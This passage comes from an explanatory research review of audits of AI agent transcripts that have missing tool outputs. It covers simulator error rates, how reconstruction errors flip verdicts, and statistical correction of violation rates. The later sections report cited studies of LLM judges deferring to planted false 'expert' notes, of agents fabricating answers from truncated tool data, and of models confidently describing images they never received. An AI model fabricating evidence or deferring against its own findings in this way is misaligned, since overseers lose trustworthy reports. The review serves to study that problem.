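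The tool outputs are simulated live, so there are no real ones to compare them with. Each test instead has a written scenario with the relevant facts, such as the customer's balance and available payment methods, and the expected final state. For example, if a customer wants to add $100 to an account, the scenario specifies a valid source of money and a final balance that is $100 higher.

The researchers ran 51 test scenarios ten times each. A judge looked for tool replies containing information that neither the scenario nor the agent's request supported. It found such information in 1.33 percent of runs, or about seven out of 510. When the researchers used the weaker GPT-4o to track the database, the rate rose to 3.61 percent. Invented information also became more common as the researchers randomly removed more facts from the scenarios.

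The effect of removing facts is the most relevant result for an audit, because a missing tool output usually removes facts too. The simulator achieved the 1.33 percent rate when people had carefully written down the facts it needed. Chuang and colleagues credit the low rate to the effort they put into the scenarios.

This 1.33 percent is not directly comparable to the 77 to 90 percent of state-changing calls on which the *EnvSimBench* models got the state wrong. PayPal's figure is the share of whole conversations in which a tool's output included something made up. *EnvSimBench* scores individual calls, and one wrong field makes a call fail. A model that fails to record a payment but invents nothing may pass PayPal's check and fail the *EnvSimBench* one.

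The studies also differ in what counts as support for an answer. Under PayPal's definition, a fact is supported if it appears in the agent's request. If the refund agent asked the order system to "confirm delivery 12 days ago", a simulator could repeat the 12 days without the judge counting it as invented. That may be acceptable when testing how an agent handles a conversation, but not in an audit.

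PayPal's figure also depends on the judge noticing inventions. In a sample of 50 conversations, two human experts and the judge all agreed 94.7 percent of the time on whether tools had invented facts. But if inventions occur in only 1.33 percent of conversations, a sample of 50 will contain fewer than one on average. High agreement on such a sample mostly shows that people and the judge can recognize conversations without invented facts, and it provides little evidence of how many inventions the judge would catch.

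Chuang and colleagues also tried different models as the simulator and judge. In the original setup, an agent using GPT-5 at high reasoning effort completed 85.8 percent of its tasks. With GPT-5 as the simulator and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, its score fell to 75.8 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, it was 86.6 percent. In the first change, the five agents' scores fell by 5 to 12 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

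A stable ranking is enough for choosing the best agent, but an auditor has to decide whether each run followed the rules. A ten-point shift means that many individual results could depend on the choice of simulator or judge. The experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from invented tool outputs, because the judges may also have disagreed about the same evidence.

### Simulators that are good enough for training

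A simulated tool can be useful for training agents even when its outputs are inaccurate. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in conversations where a small language model played both the user and the tools. They write of the simulator that "we do not require it to perfectly reproduce the real world". Their example is a weather tool that reports light rain and 52°F in Seattle. For training, the report's accuracy matters less than whether the agent chose the right tool, entered the right city and date, and used the answer correctly.

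Their results support that argument. After training with their system, TRUSTEE, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 39.9 to 46.4 percent on a test of multi-turn tool use. The simulator that supplied the tool outputs was built on the same starting model, so the improvement didn't require a more capable one. An audit has a different purpose. For example, if a customer bought travel insurance that pays out when it rains, an auditor needs to know whether it really rained.

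TRUSTEE also shows that plausibility ratings and accuracy tests can give different results for similar material. An AI judge gave the simulated tools an average plausibility rating of 3.77 out of 5 in 100 conversations. The average rose to 4.82 when Tang and colleagues used tools from EnvScaler, the project that also supplied the systems for *EnvSimBench*. Yet without reasoning, the much larger models in *EnvSimBench* predicted the correct state for at most 23 percent of state-changing calls.

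The two results come from different calls and models, so the gap doesn't measure how far the judge was mistaken. But the judge rated how good the simulation seemed, without comparing each output with what the real program would have returned, so a simulation can score highly and still contain many factual errors. The ratings also didn't predict the benefits for training very well. Another model learned less from the EnvScaler tools than from the original ones, even though the EnvScaler tools were rated higher. Tang and colleagues suggest that this was because the tasks were harder and the range of tools narrower.

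Their work also gives a reason not to rely on exact match alone. They checked 20 agent runs that an automatic scorer had marked wrong and found that half were right. In seven of those ten, the scorer had been too strict. It was scoring the agent's tool calls rather than the tools' replies, but the same problem can arise when a program compares reconstructed outputs with real ones. An auditor should treat "$180" and "180.00 USD" as the same refund, but not 12 days and 47 days as the same delivery time.

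An earlier attempt to imitate real tools produced a similar split between accuracy and plausibility. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model, MirrorAPI, on about 95,000 request-response pairs from more than 7,000 online services. Most of the responses were real, and the researchers generated others from real examples. They tested MirrorAPI on services from its training data and on unfamiliar ones.

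BLEU measures how closely an inferred output matches the real one by counting shared words and short phrases, with 100 being a perfect match. On successful requests, MirrorAPI did much better when it had seen the service before, scoring 74 to 86 on familiar services but only 36 on unfamiliar ones. On failed requests to unfamiliar services it scored 90, perhaps because many services use similar error messages.

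A judge also rated whether each response followed the service's documentation and answered the request. On successful calls to unfamiliar services, the judge rated OpenAI's o1-preview higher than MirrorAPI, 7.7 against 6.9 out of 10. But o1-preview's responses were less similar to the real ones, with a BLEU score of 19 against MirrorAPI's 36, so an auditor choosing a model by the judge's rating would have picked the worse match.

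Accuracy also depends on the kind of environment the model has to imitate. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that trained models predicted the next state with 99 percent accuracy in the household game ALFWorld and 98 percent in SciWorld, a text-based science environment. On StableToolBench, which uses a wide range of online tools, they reached an F1 score of 49 percent. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the gap between these scores is only a rough comparison. A game has fixed rules that a model can learn, while an online service can return facts that appear nowhere in its instructions.

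### Errors over several missing steps

An audit may have to fill more than one gap, and small error rates can then add up. Chuang and colleagues asked three people to check 50 points in their simulated conversations where a model had inferred the current state of the database. A majority judged the inferred state to be correct 92 percent of the time. If ten such inferences each have a 92 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

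0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

Although each step looks fairly reliable, more than half of the ten-step runs would contain at least one error. This figure is illustrative, not measured. The model could read the tools' replies when inferring the state, whereas an auditor using reconstruction is missing some of them. The sample was also small, with 46 correct answers out of 50. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for that result is about 81 to 97 percent, which would put the chance of ten correct steps between about 12 and 72 percent.

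The errors may not be independent. If a model misunderstands how one tool works, it may make the same mistake every time it infers that tool's output. The errors would then be concentrated in certain runs, leaving more of the others completely correct. If accuracy averages 92 percent at each of ten steps, the share of error-free runs could be anywhere from 20 to 92 percent. It would be 92 percent if all the errors fell in the same 8 percent of runs, and 20 percent if no run contained more than one error.

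One mistake can also cause others. If a model wrongly infers that an agent canceled an order, it may then invent a refund, an updated balance and a confirmation email. To avoid building on earlier mistakes, Chuang and colleagues had their model reread the whole conversation at each step instead of updating its previous answer. Liu and colleagues gave their models the true state before every call, so their scores don't include this accumulated error.

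A real output after the gap can stop the errors from spreading. If the transcript later includes a real account balance, the model can use it to correct its picture of the account, even if it can't recover every transaction in between. The number of gaps also matters less than whether the missing outputs contain facts the rule requires. If ten outputs are missing and only the one with the delivery date affects a refund, the audit depends on only that one being right.

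### Newer measurements and masking tests

*MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict what machine-learning programs will print, given the complete program and information about where it will run. Asking the model to predict three additional fields along with the printed text raised its agreement with the real text from 59.4 to 62.8 percent. This is higher than the state scores in *EnvSimBench*, but the task was more specialized and the study measured something different.

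*Seer* (2026) shows predicted search results and web pages alongside the real ones. It describes these as examples, not an estimate of average accuracy, so they can show what kinds of errors occur but not how often. In *Firefly* (2026), 78.9 percent of the simulated responses were exact copies of saved real outputs. A language model wrote responses for some of the requests that had no exact match. Of those written in JSON, a common data format, 0.65 percent had broken syntax. This shows that the model could follow the format, but not that its facts were right.

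A masking test would measure reconstruction more directly. Researchers would hide some of the real tool outputs in complete audit transcripts, ask a model to reconstruct them, and compare the results with the originals. No published test of this kind on real audit transcripts is known. The benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld* comes close because it compares predictions with real outputs, but the models predict each output without seeing later steps in the run. It also grades whole outputs instead of checking the particular facts an audit rule needs. *Gecko* (2026) compares how accurate a judge is when the tools are real and when they are simulated, which measures the effect on judgments rather than how closely the outputs match.

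Nian and colleagues deliberately damaged records to test their method of tracing which agent wrote each passage, but they didn't try to recover tool outputs. They removed agents' names, mixed up the boundaries between messages and replaced sensitive text. With the names removed, the method identified the correct agent for 22 to 24 percent of the text, compared with no more than about 4 percent for other methods.

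*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a study of real workplace sessions, takes a more cautious approach to missing text. It restored a partly redacted web link only if the surrounding text pointed to a single link in the original session, or if that session contained only one possible link to the same website. Otherwise, it rejected the example. The paper doesn't report how often the restored links were wrong.

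## How reconstruction errors turn into wrong verdicts

A wrong output changes a verdict only if it changes a fact that the rule depends on. Without direct measurements from real audits, an auditor has to estimate the effect from the logic of the rule, from statistics and from experiments with simulated tools.

### Harmless and decisive errors

Suppose the model reconstructs the missing order lookup with the wrong carrier and a delivery date 44 days before the refund instead of 47. Two of the six fields are wrong, but the judge still finds the violation because the rule doesn't use the carrier and both 44 and 47 days exceed the 30-day limit. The earlier reconstruction has only one error, a delivery date 12 days before the refund, but it leads the judge to clear the run.

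A wrong guess changes the verdict only when the guess and the true value fall on opposite sides of the limit, so a small error can matter more than a large one. Suppose refunds are allowed up to 30 days after a parcel arrives. If the parcel arrived 31 days before the refund and the model guesses 29, the two-day error reverses the verdict. A guess of 60 days when the true figure is 200 is off by 140 days, but both figures are over the limit, so the verdict doesn't change.

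Whether an error changes the verdict can also depend on which rule applies. Suppose the shop allows 45 days for orders sent with a slow overseas carrier. If the model wrongly names that carrier and says the order was delivered 44 days ago, the judge will clear a refund that was too late even under the 45-day limit. Even when the error doesn't change the verdict, a finding that cites "44 days" contains a false statement, which the shop could disprove by checking the order.

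### Which way the verdicts shift

A model that fills in a missing tool result will tend to write what that call usually returns. Most lookups succeed, and most refund requests meet the deadline. Error messages, refusals and warnings are rare, but they are often what the auditor is looking for. If the order system replied "manager approval required" and the agent paid anyway, a reconstructed reply of "eligible for refund" removes the violation from the record. Guessing the typical result should therefore cause the audit to miss violations. This is an inference with some support from related settings, not a measured result.

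Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents completed 63.6 percent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 percent with customers played by a language model. The simulated customers volunteered the relevant details, put up with the agent's mistakes and never got really annoyed. Sometimes designers deliberately make a simulator avoid failures. The prompt for *Gecko*'s tool simulator requires it to make up realistic data when a query asks for something absent from the known state, instead of returning "not found" or an error. This lets a practice run continue, but in an audit it would hide every failed lookup.

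Other simulators err in the opposite direction. Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) sorted the mistakes of a language model that simulated tools in *SynthTools*. In 58.3 percent of the mistakes, the model invented an error in response to a valid call. In 31.5 percent it got the status right but the content wrong, and in 10.0 percent it reported success when the tool should have refused. Wang and colleagues report a milder bias of the same kind in their documentation-only simulator and attribute it to constraints that the model invented.

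These results may not hold in an audit. Castellani and colleagues deliberately included many invalid calls, which affects the mix of mistakes, and a language model did most of the grading. Their simulator also had no information about what came after the call. An audit transcript includes the agent's later steps, which probably push a reconstruction back towards success.

An invented error can hide a real violation or make the judge report a false one. Suppose the refund tool's reply is missing and the model fills in "refund declined". Under the 30-day rule, the judge misses a late refund because it appears not to have gone through. Under a rule that agents must report tool outputs correctly, the same invented reply makes a truthful "I've sent your refund" look false. Castellani and colleagues regard their simulator's bias towards errors as favorable because a false rejection triggers another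 attempt. Nothing prompts an audit pipeline to retry, since an invented refusal looks the same as a real one.

The wording of the request may also cause false violations. If the prompt says that the shop suspects the agent of paying improper refunds and then asks for the missing order record, the model may write a record that fits the suspicion, with a delivery date 45 days back. That would happen to give the right verdict in the running example, but it would wrongly find a violation if the customer had received the parcel only 12 days earlier. This claim also rests on reasoning, since no known experiment has tested it with audit prompts. It is plausible because the prompt is one of the few things that determine the model's guess, and designers already use prompts to choose between success and error, as in *Gecko*.

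Both biases could occur in one pipeline. If auditors use suspicious prompts only for runs that somebody has complained about, false violations will be concentrated in those runs and missed violations in the rest. The audit would then seem to confirm that complaints are a reliable sign of misconduct.

### Outputs missing for a reason

These problems would be easier to handle if outputs disappeared by chance. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. Suppose the shop's software cuts off long order records. Failed deliveries, complaints and exchanges all make a record longer, and they may also make a late refund more likely. If so, the runs with gaps would contain more violations than the complete ones, and a model that learned what a normal order looks like from complete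 runs would fill the gaps too favorably.

There is some evidence that agents give unreliable answers more often when a tool returns incomplete but plausible data than when it plainly fails. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks and made tools fail in nine ways, for a total of 2,100 runs. When a tool returned an incomplete but plausible result, the agents stated wrong or unsupported answers as fact in 38.3 percent of runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, they did so in 15.3 percent of runs, and in 78.1 percent they admitted that they lacked the data or gave no result. In one run, an agent that received half the rows of a table reported total revenue of $32,000, when the real total was $48,750.

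A truncated output is a reason to check the agent's later claims more closely, but only if the agent received the truncated version. If the software shortened only the stored copy, the agent received the full output.

Suppose a shop audits 1,000 refunds, and 200 of the order lookups are missing. Sixteen of the 800 complete runs broke the rule (2 percent), as did 20 of the 200 with gaps (10 percent), so the true rate is 36 in 1,000, or 3.6 percent. If the model fills every gap with a recent delivery date and the judge makes no other mistakes, the audit misses those 20 violations and reports 1.6 percent. A standard 95 percent confidence interval, calculated as if all 1,000 outputs were real, would run from about 1.0 to 2.6 percent and exclude the true rate.

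Without the guesses, the auditor would know only that between 16 and 216 of the refunds, or 1.6 to 21.6 percent, broke the rule. That range is wide, but it contains the true figure. Writing one value into each gap replaces the range with a single figure, in this case the lowest one possible. The pipeline could instead draw several values for each gap, a method called multiple imputation. The spread of results would show that the answer is uncertain, but it would be accurate only if the draws reflected how often refunds with missing values were late, which the pipeline can't determine from the 800 complete runs.

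Medical researchers face the same problem when people refuse a test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a study of 244 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 19 declined a rapid HIV test. Of the 225 who took it, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. The women who declined were on average younger and better educated, and a larger share of them reported exchanging sex for cash. Giving extra weight to tested women who resembled those who declined raised the figure only to 5.4 percent.

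That adjustment works if the recorded traits explain the difference between the two groups, but it would fail if some women declined because they already suspected the result. The rate could be as high as 31 in 244, or 12.7 percent, if all 19 would have tested positive. An auditor could make a similar adjustment by giving more weight to complete runs that resemble the incomplete ones in refund size or product type. This would estimate a rate for the whole group without inventing an order record for any customer, but it couldn't decide an individual case.

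### The measured violation rate

The effect of wrong verdicts on an audit's overall result depends on how common violations are. Let π be the true share of runs that broke the rule. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of violating runs that the pipeline flags. Specificity, Sp, is the share of compliant runs that it clears. The measured violation rate, p, is then

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. The share of flags that are correct, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives under its medical name, positive predictive value, is

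Se × π / p

When violations are rare, even a small error rate among compliant runs can produce most of the flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of content. If 0.1 percent of views go to content that breaks a policy, and the model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Missing some of the real violations distorts the measured rate much less.

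### A judge on real and simulated tool runs

*Gecko*, a live simulation in which agents rehearse tool calls before making real ones, comes closest to measuring how invented outputs affect these error rates. Its designers had no real responses to compare with the simulated ones, so they tested the simulation indirectly, by having a language model judge whether attempts succeeded with real tools and with simulated ones. They used multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. To establish whether an attempt had really succeeded, they ran the real tools and used fixed rules to compare the resulting state with the correct one.

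With simulated tools, the judge recognized 91.3 percent of the successes, down from 96.7 percent. It recognized 87.5 percent of the failures in both cases.

Suppose an audit had the same error rates, with task failure standing in for a rule violation, and 2 percent of runs broke the rule. Of 10,000 runs, 200 would break the rule and 9,800 would comply.

| | Real tools | Simulated tools |
|---|---|---|
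| Successes recognized (measured) | 96.7% | 91.3% |
| Failures recognized (measured) | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Violations flagged, of 200 (calculated) | 175 | 175 |
| Compliant runs flagged, of 9,800 (calculated) | 323 | 853 |
| Measured violation rate (calculated) | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| Share of flags that are correct (calculated) | 35% | 17% |

Using simulated outputs instead of real ones raises the false alarm rate from 3.3 to 8.7 percent of compliant runs. This halves the share of flags that are correct, from about one in three to one in six.

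*Gecko* doesn't give the number of tasks behind its percentages or any margin of error, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. In 100 successful attempts, the drop would amount to five or six verdicts, some of which could be due to chance. Although the figures for failures are identical, the judge may have missed different failures with real tools than with simulated ones.

Treating task failure as a rule violation is a large assumption. In the running example, the agent did what the customer wanted by paying the refund, so a judge of task success might pass the run because of the payment that broke the rule. An agent can also fail at a task without breaking any rule. The calculation assumes that a judge recognizes task failures and rule violations equally well. It also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same when violations are rare, but failures were common in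 the benchmark, where GPT-4o on its own failed 39 percent of the tasks.

The simulator's task was also easier than filling gaps in the refund audit. The Berkeley tasks come with their databases, so the simulator could know what the tools should find. In another benchmark, τ²-bench, the databases of orders and reservations are hidden. Rehearsing with *Gecko* on that benchmark raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 65.3 to 67.4 percent when every tool was simulated, and to 71.8 percent when the lookups went to the real database. These figures measure the agent's performance, not the judge's accuracy, but they suggest that invented lookups are a particular weak point. *Gecko* warns that simulated outputs may differ from real ones when a tool relies on a hidden database.

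An audit may need to reconstruct outputs in only some runs. If 10 percent of runs had gaps and the judge was as accurate on the remaining runs as it was with real tools, the false alarm rate would be 3.8 percent, and 32 percent of flags would be correct.

The extra errors in *Gecko* were all false alarms, although guessing the typical result should mainly hide violations. The simulated tools may have introduced small inconsistencies that made good work look unfinished, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. An auditor therefore can't assume that reconstruction errors will mostly hide violations or mostly raise false alarms.

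### Correcting the measured rate, and when that fails

If the auditor knows both error rates, the formula for the measured rate can be turned around:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening. For the simulated-tool column of the table, it gives (0.103 + 0.913 − 1) / (0.875 + 0.913 − 1), or about 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2 percent.

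The error rates must come from runs like those in the audit. If the auditor had measured the judge only on complete transcripts and used the real-tool specificity of 96.7 percent, the same calculation would give 8.3 percent, about four times the true rate. In the example with 200 missing lookups, the judge is perfect on complete transcripts, so a correction based on those would leave the reported 1.6 percent unchanged, even though the pipeline caught only 16 of 36 violations. Because risky content may be harder to label, Dobi and colleagues measure their labeler's errors on samples drawn in the same way as the content they report on.

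Correcting a judge's verdicts with borrowed error rates can make the result less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. One model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the judges were much worse at grading its answers. One judge's raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind (95 percent interval roughly 19 to 49). The same could happen if an auditor used one set of error rates to compare an agent with complete logs to one whose logs had many gaps.

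The correction also fails when Se + Sp equals 1, because the denominator is then zero. The pipeline then flags compliant and violating runs at the same rate, so its flags contain no information about the true rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated check that flagged none of 100 conversations with a food-ordering agent, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Nobody had connected the check to the judge's quality scores, and no formula could recover the defect rate from zero flags. A pipeline that fills every missing lookup with a recent delivery date likewise clears all of those runs, both compliant and violating, so the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

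Just above that point, the correction is unstable. It also gives an impossible, negative estimate when the measured rate is lower than the false alarm rate, 1 − Sp. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the judge's specificity was 96.8 percent, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the measured rate fell below 3.2 percent. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalog was estimated from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

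When violations are rare, measuring error rates on a small sample can leave the corrected estimate very uncertain. In the HIV study, the correction lowered the estimate from 5.3 to 2.4 percent, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on just 32 HIV-negative women. If an auditor estimated the 91.3 percent specificity in the *Gecko* illustration from 100 compliant runs, that alone would give the corrected 2 percent a margin of error of about seven percentage points in either direction.

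Even a perfect correction fixes only the overall rate, not the individual verdicts. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* got 24 labels wrong, but the measured rate was off by only four percentage points because its eight false positives partly offset its 16 false negatives. In the 2 percent illustration, the corrected rate is exactly right, but the list of flagged runs still includes 853 in which the agent followed the rule.

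## What judges do with incomplete or false records

A judge could in principle limit the harm from a bad reconstruction. If an invented order record puts the delivery 12 days before the refund and a genuine shipping notice puts it 47 days before, a careful judge would detect the conflict and either rely on the shipping notice or return "undetermined". A judge could also decline to decide when the record has an obvious gap.

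No known experiment has given judges reconstructed tool outputs and measured how often they do either. The closest evidence comes from judges that received incomplete records, false notes or no evidence at all. Most of it suggests that an auditor shouldn't rely on the judge to catch the problem.

### A silent record against the documents themselves

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an out-of-date document. They used 48 internet standards, known as RFCs, that newer ones had replaced. Each question asked which document specified some technology on a given date, and the faulty answer cited the old standard for a date after its replacement was published. The judge saw the title, date and abstract of both standards. The researchers had cut any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement or named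 the other document, so the judge usually had to infer that one standard had replaced the other.

In some conditions the judge also received one line from an amendment record, a list of which standards have replaced which. With a correct line, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, about as many as a simple lookup in the record would catch. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

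| Judge | Texts only | Line reads "in force" | Line reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", labeled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges caught more faults when given no record than when given the incomplete one, although they had the same two texts each time. They usually passed the faulty answers without comment. Gemini raised no objection in any of its 23 misses, even when the newer document's title was "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic".

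The line "no replacement recorded" was true but recovered few of the lost catches, so an omission can mislead a judge even when the record contains no false statement. The drop recurred when the researchers deleted a second random set of 24 replacements, half of which were also in the first set. Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0.

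Labeling the line as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. Claude had lost only eight catches, so its recovery was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The warning also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers that cited a standard which a newer document had updated but not replaced. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of these, Gemini six and Claude nine. With the record, which correctly listed the standards as in force, GPT-5.5 and Gemini flagged none and Claude flagged four. The warning raised the counts to eight, six and seven. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts and didn't weigh the two against each other in each case.

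The reply format explains some of the judges' failures to report faults, at least for Gemini. In a later run, the researchers let judges give "the record conflicts with the evidence" as a reason for an objection. Gemini gave that reason for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

This test is fairly close to a judge reading a reconstructed output, because the judge receives what looks like an official lookup result. But the error in the test is an omission from a real record, and the judge can always see evidence that contradicts it. In the refund audit, nothing in the transcript contradicts the invented delivery date. Labeling that date "unverified" might prompt the judge to check the rest of the transcript, but the only delivery date there is in the agent's message.

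The size of the effect is uncertain because each set had only 24 faults, all from one collection of technical standards. Claude's result also varied a lot with the choice of deletions. In a pilot with a different set, it kept 10 of its 11 catches when given the incomplete record.

### False notes and judges that can check for themselves

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four judges decide whether an agent had completed its task. Each judge could read the full transcript and use tools to examine the results, for example by querying a database or running code. The researchers first recorded the judge's verdict on each run, then repeated the test with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. They measured the harm by counting how many correct verdicts became wrong.

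In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there and passed the run with 0.99 confidence. With the note, it again found all 200 rows, but wrote that it deferred to the expert and failed the run with 0.70 confidence. These confidences are for opposite verdicts, so the difference isn't a drop in a single score.

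The note left most correct verdicts unchanged. Across the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, it overturned 31 percent of correct verdicts on average, or 26 percent when every verdict counts equally. The corresponding figures were 11 and 8 percent for a weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the run.

The results also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 10 of 393 correct verdicts (3 percent) on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks with tests that the judge could run. Qwen3-235B changed 36 of 47 (77 percent) on a set of database tasks. The tests may have helped Sonnet keep its verdicts despite the note, but Sonnet had also produced the repairs it was judging, so it may have favored its own work.

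Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge but also the easiest to mislead. Its accuracy fell from 76.3 percent without the note to 47.0 percent when the note pointed to the wrong verdict, while Sonnet's fell from 74.7 to 66.8 percent.

To find out why verdicts changed, the researchers had a panel of three models compare each judge's investigation with and without the note. For the two Claude judges, the panel attributed 67 to 75 percent of the harmful changes to deference, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it, as in the database case. Other judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented a reason to agree with the note.

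Unlike the note, a reconstructed output supplies a fact rather than telling the judge what to conclude. It also appears in the middle of the transcript, where the note had only about half as much effect as in the judge's instructions. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues told Sonnet that a run contained certain kinds of error, varied the source they gave for this claim, and measured how many more of the listed errors Sonnet reported. The claim had 80 percent of its maximum possible effect when they attributed it to a domain expert, 54 percent for an automated checker and 38 percent for an earlier LLM judge.

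A judge might therefore give less weight to a reconstruction clearly marked as a model's work, though nobody has tested this. But a judge that reads a reconstructed lookup usually can't query the real database, so it is less likely to find an error than the judges in this study were.

On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did. On the database tasks, the rates were 61 and 34 percent, respectively. Telling the judge in an audit prompt that the shop suspects the agent could therefore bias its verdict, even when every tool output is genuine.

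When one extra line in the instructions warned Sonnet that any earlier review might be unreliable, the note overturned 5 percent of Sonnet's correct verdicts, down from 18 percent. But it also corrected only 12 percent of Sonnet's wrong verdicts, down from 30 percent. Across all four judges, about a third of such corrections came from a useful check that the judge had skipped the first time.

Shah and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether judges follow false signals. In work by Lee and others, judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. But Liu and Gao found that models checking code missed more faults after receiving false assurances from an analysis tool. In tests by Yang and others, agents accepted corrupted outputs more than a third of the time for every tool tested, and they rarely warned the user.

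One possible reason for the difference is that a judge can often recognize a wrong reference answer by solving the problem itself. It can't work out when a customer's parcel arrived that way, so Lee's result offers little reassurance about a reconstructed order record.

### Judges that decide without enough evidence

Leaving the gap open avoids adding a false record, but only if the judge then declines to decide. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied how often judges decline when allowed to. The judges checked factual claims against supplied evidence and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". The table shows how often they chose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was one of the other two.

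| Judge | Took a side on conflicting evidence (150 claims) | Took a side on insufficient evidence (35 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |

The judges usually declined to take a side on conflicting claims, but Xu's prompt strongly encouraged them to answer "conflicting." Xu explained when that verdict applied, told the judges not to reduce a conflict to one side, and included three worked examples. When the prompt only listed the four verdicts, the judges took a side on 59 to 64 percent of the conflicting claims.

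The judges often identified the conflict in the evidence even when their verdicts ignored it. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether the evidence contained material on both sides. It answered yes and quoted a passage from each side for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 28 of 45. The other two judges failed Xu's reliability checks for this test.

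Confidence scores would not have filtered out these errors. In an earlier panel of three models, average confidence was 0.90 when the panel wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it correctly chose "supports" or "refutes". A cutoff high enough to remove most of the errors would also have removed many correct verdicts.

The claims with insufficient evidence are more like a transcript with a missing output than one with a reconstructed output. They suggest that a judge may clear or condemn the refund even if the pipeline leaves the delivery date blank. Filling in the date could make a definite verdict even more likely, because the transcript would no longer look incomplete.

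The rates in the last column are imprecise because there are only 35 such claims. On a second dataset, which Xu built by combining pieces of evidence, three of the four judges took a side more often when the evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted. The results also depend on the datasets' labels, because Xu planned an independent human review but did not complete it.

### Answers about inputs that never arrived

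A judge may fill a gap without being asked to, as models have done when questioned about images they never received. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Claude, cites OpenAI's tests of its own models. It reports that o3 gave confident answers about images deleted from the prompt 86.7 percent of the time, and that GPT-5 did so 9 percent of the time. The essay is a secondary source for both figures.

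*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in models of GPT-5's generation. The researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images in 20 subject areas without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described the absent images more than 60 percent of the time. With added instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

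The gap between 9 and 60 percent suggests that the rate depends heavily on the questions and instructions, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in an audit. Neither set of figures covers the frontier models released later in 2026.

Models sometimes invent abnormal findings rather than ordinary ones. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, repeating each question 200 times. Across the five kinds of image, it reported diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. A judge that fills a gap in an audit could likewise invent evidence of a violation, although a judge that guesses the usual result would tend to hide a real violation.

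Models scored well on many image benchmarks without the images, but their scores fell when Asadi and colleagues told them that no image was available and asked them to guess. The researchers suggest that an explicit request to guess makes a model more cautious. If so, marking a tool output as missing may be safer than leaving an empty field for the judge to notice, but the study did not test audits.

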